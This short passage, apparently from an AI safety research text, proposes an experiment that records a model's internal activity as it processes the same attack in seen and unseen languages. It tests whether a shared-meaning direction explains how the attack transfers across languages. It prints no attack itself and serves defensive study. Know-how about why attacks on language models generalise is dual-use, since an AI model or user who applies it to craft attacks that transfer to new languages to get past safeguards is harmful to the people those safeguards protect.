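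Researchers could test the shared-meaning explanation directly by recording a model's internal activity as it processes the same attack in seen and unseen languages. If the explanation is right, attacks that move this activity further along a shared direction should succeed more often in unseen languages, after adjusting for baseline rates and comprehension. Cancelling that movement should stop the attack in unseen languages but leave any part of its success that depends on the attack language.
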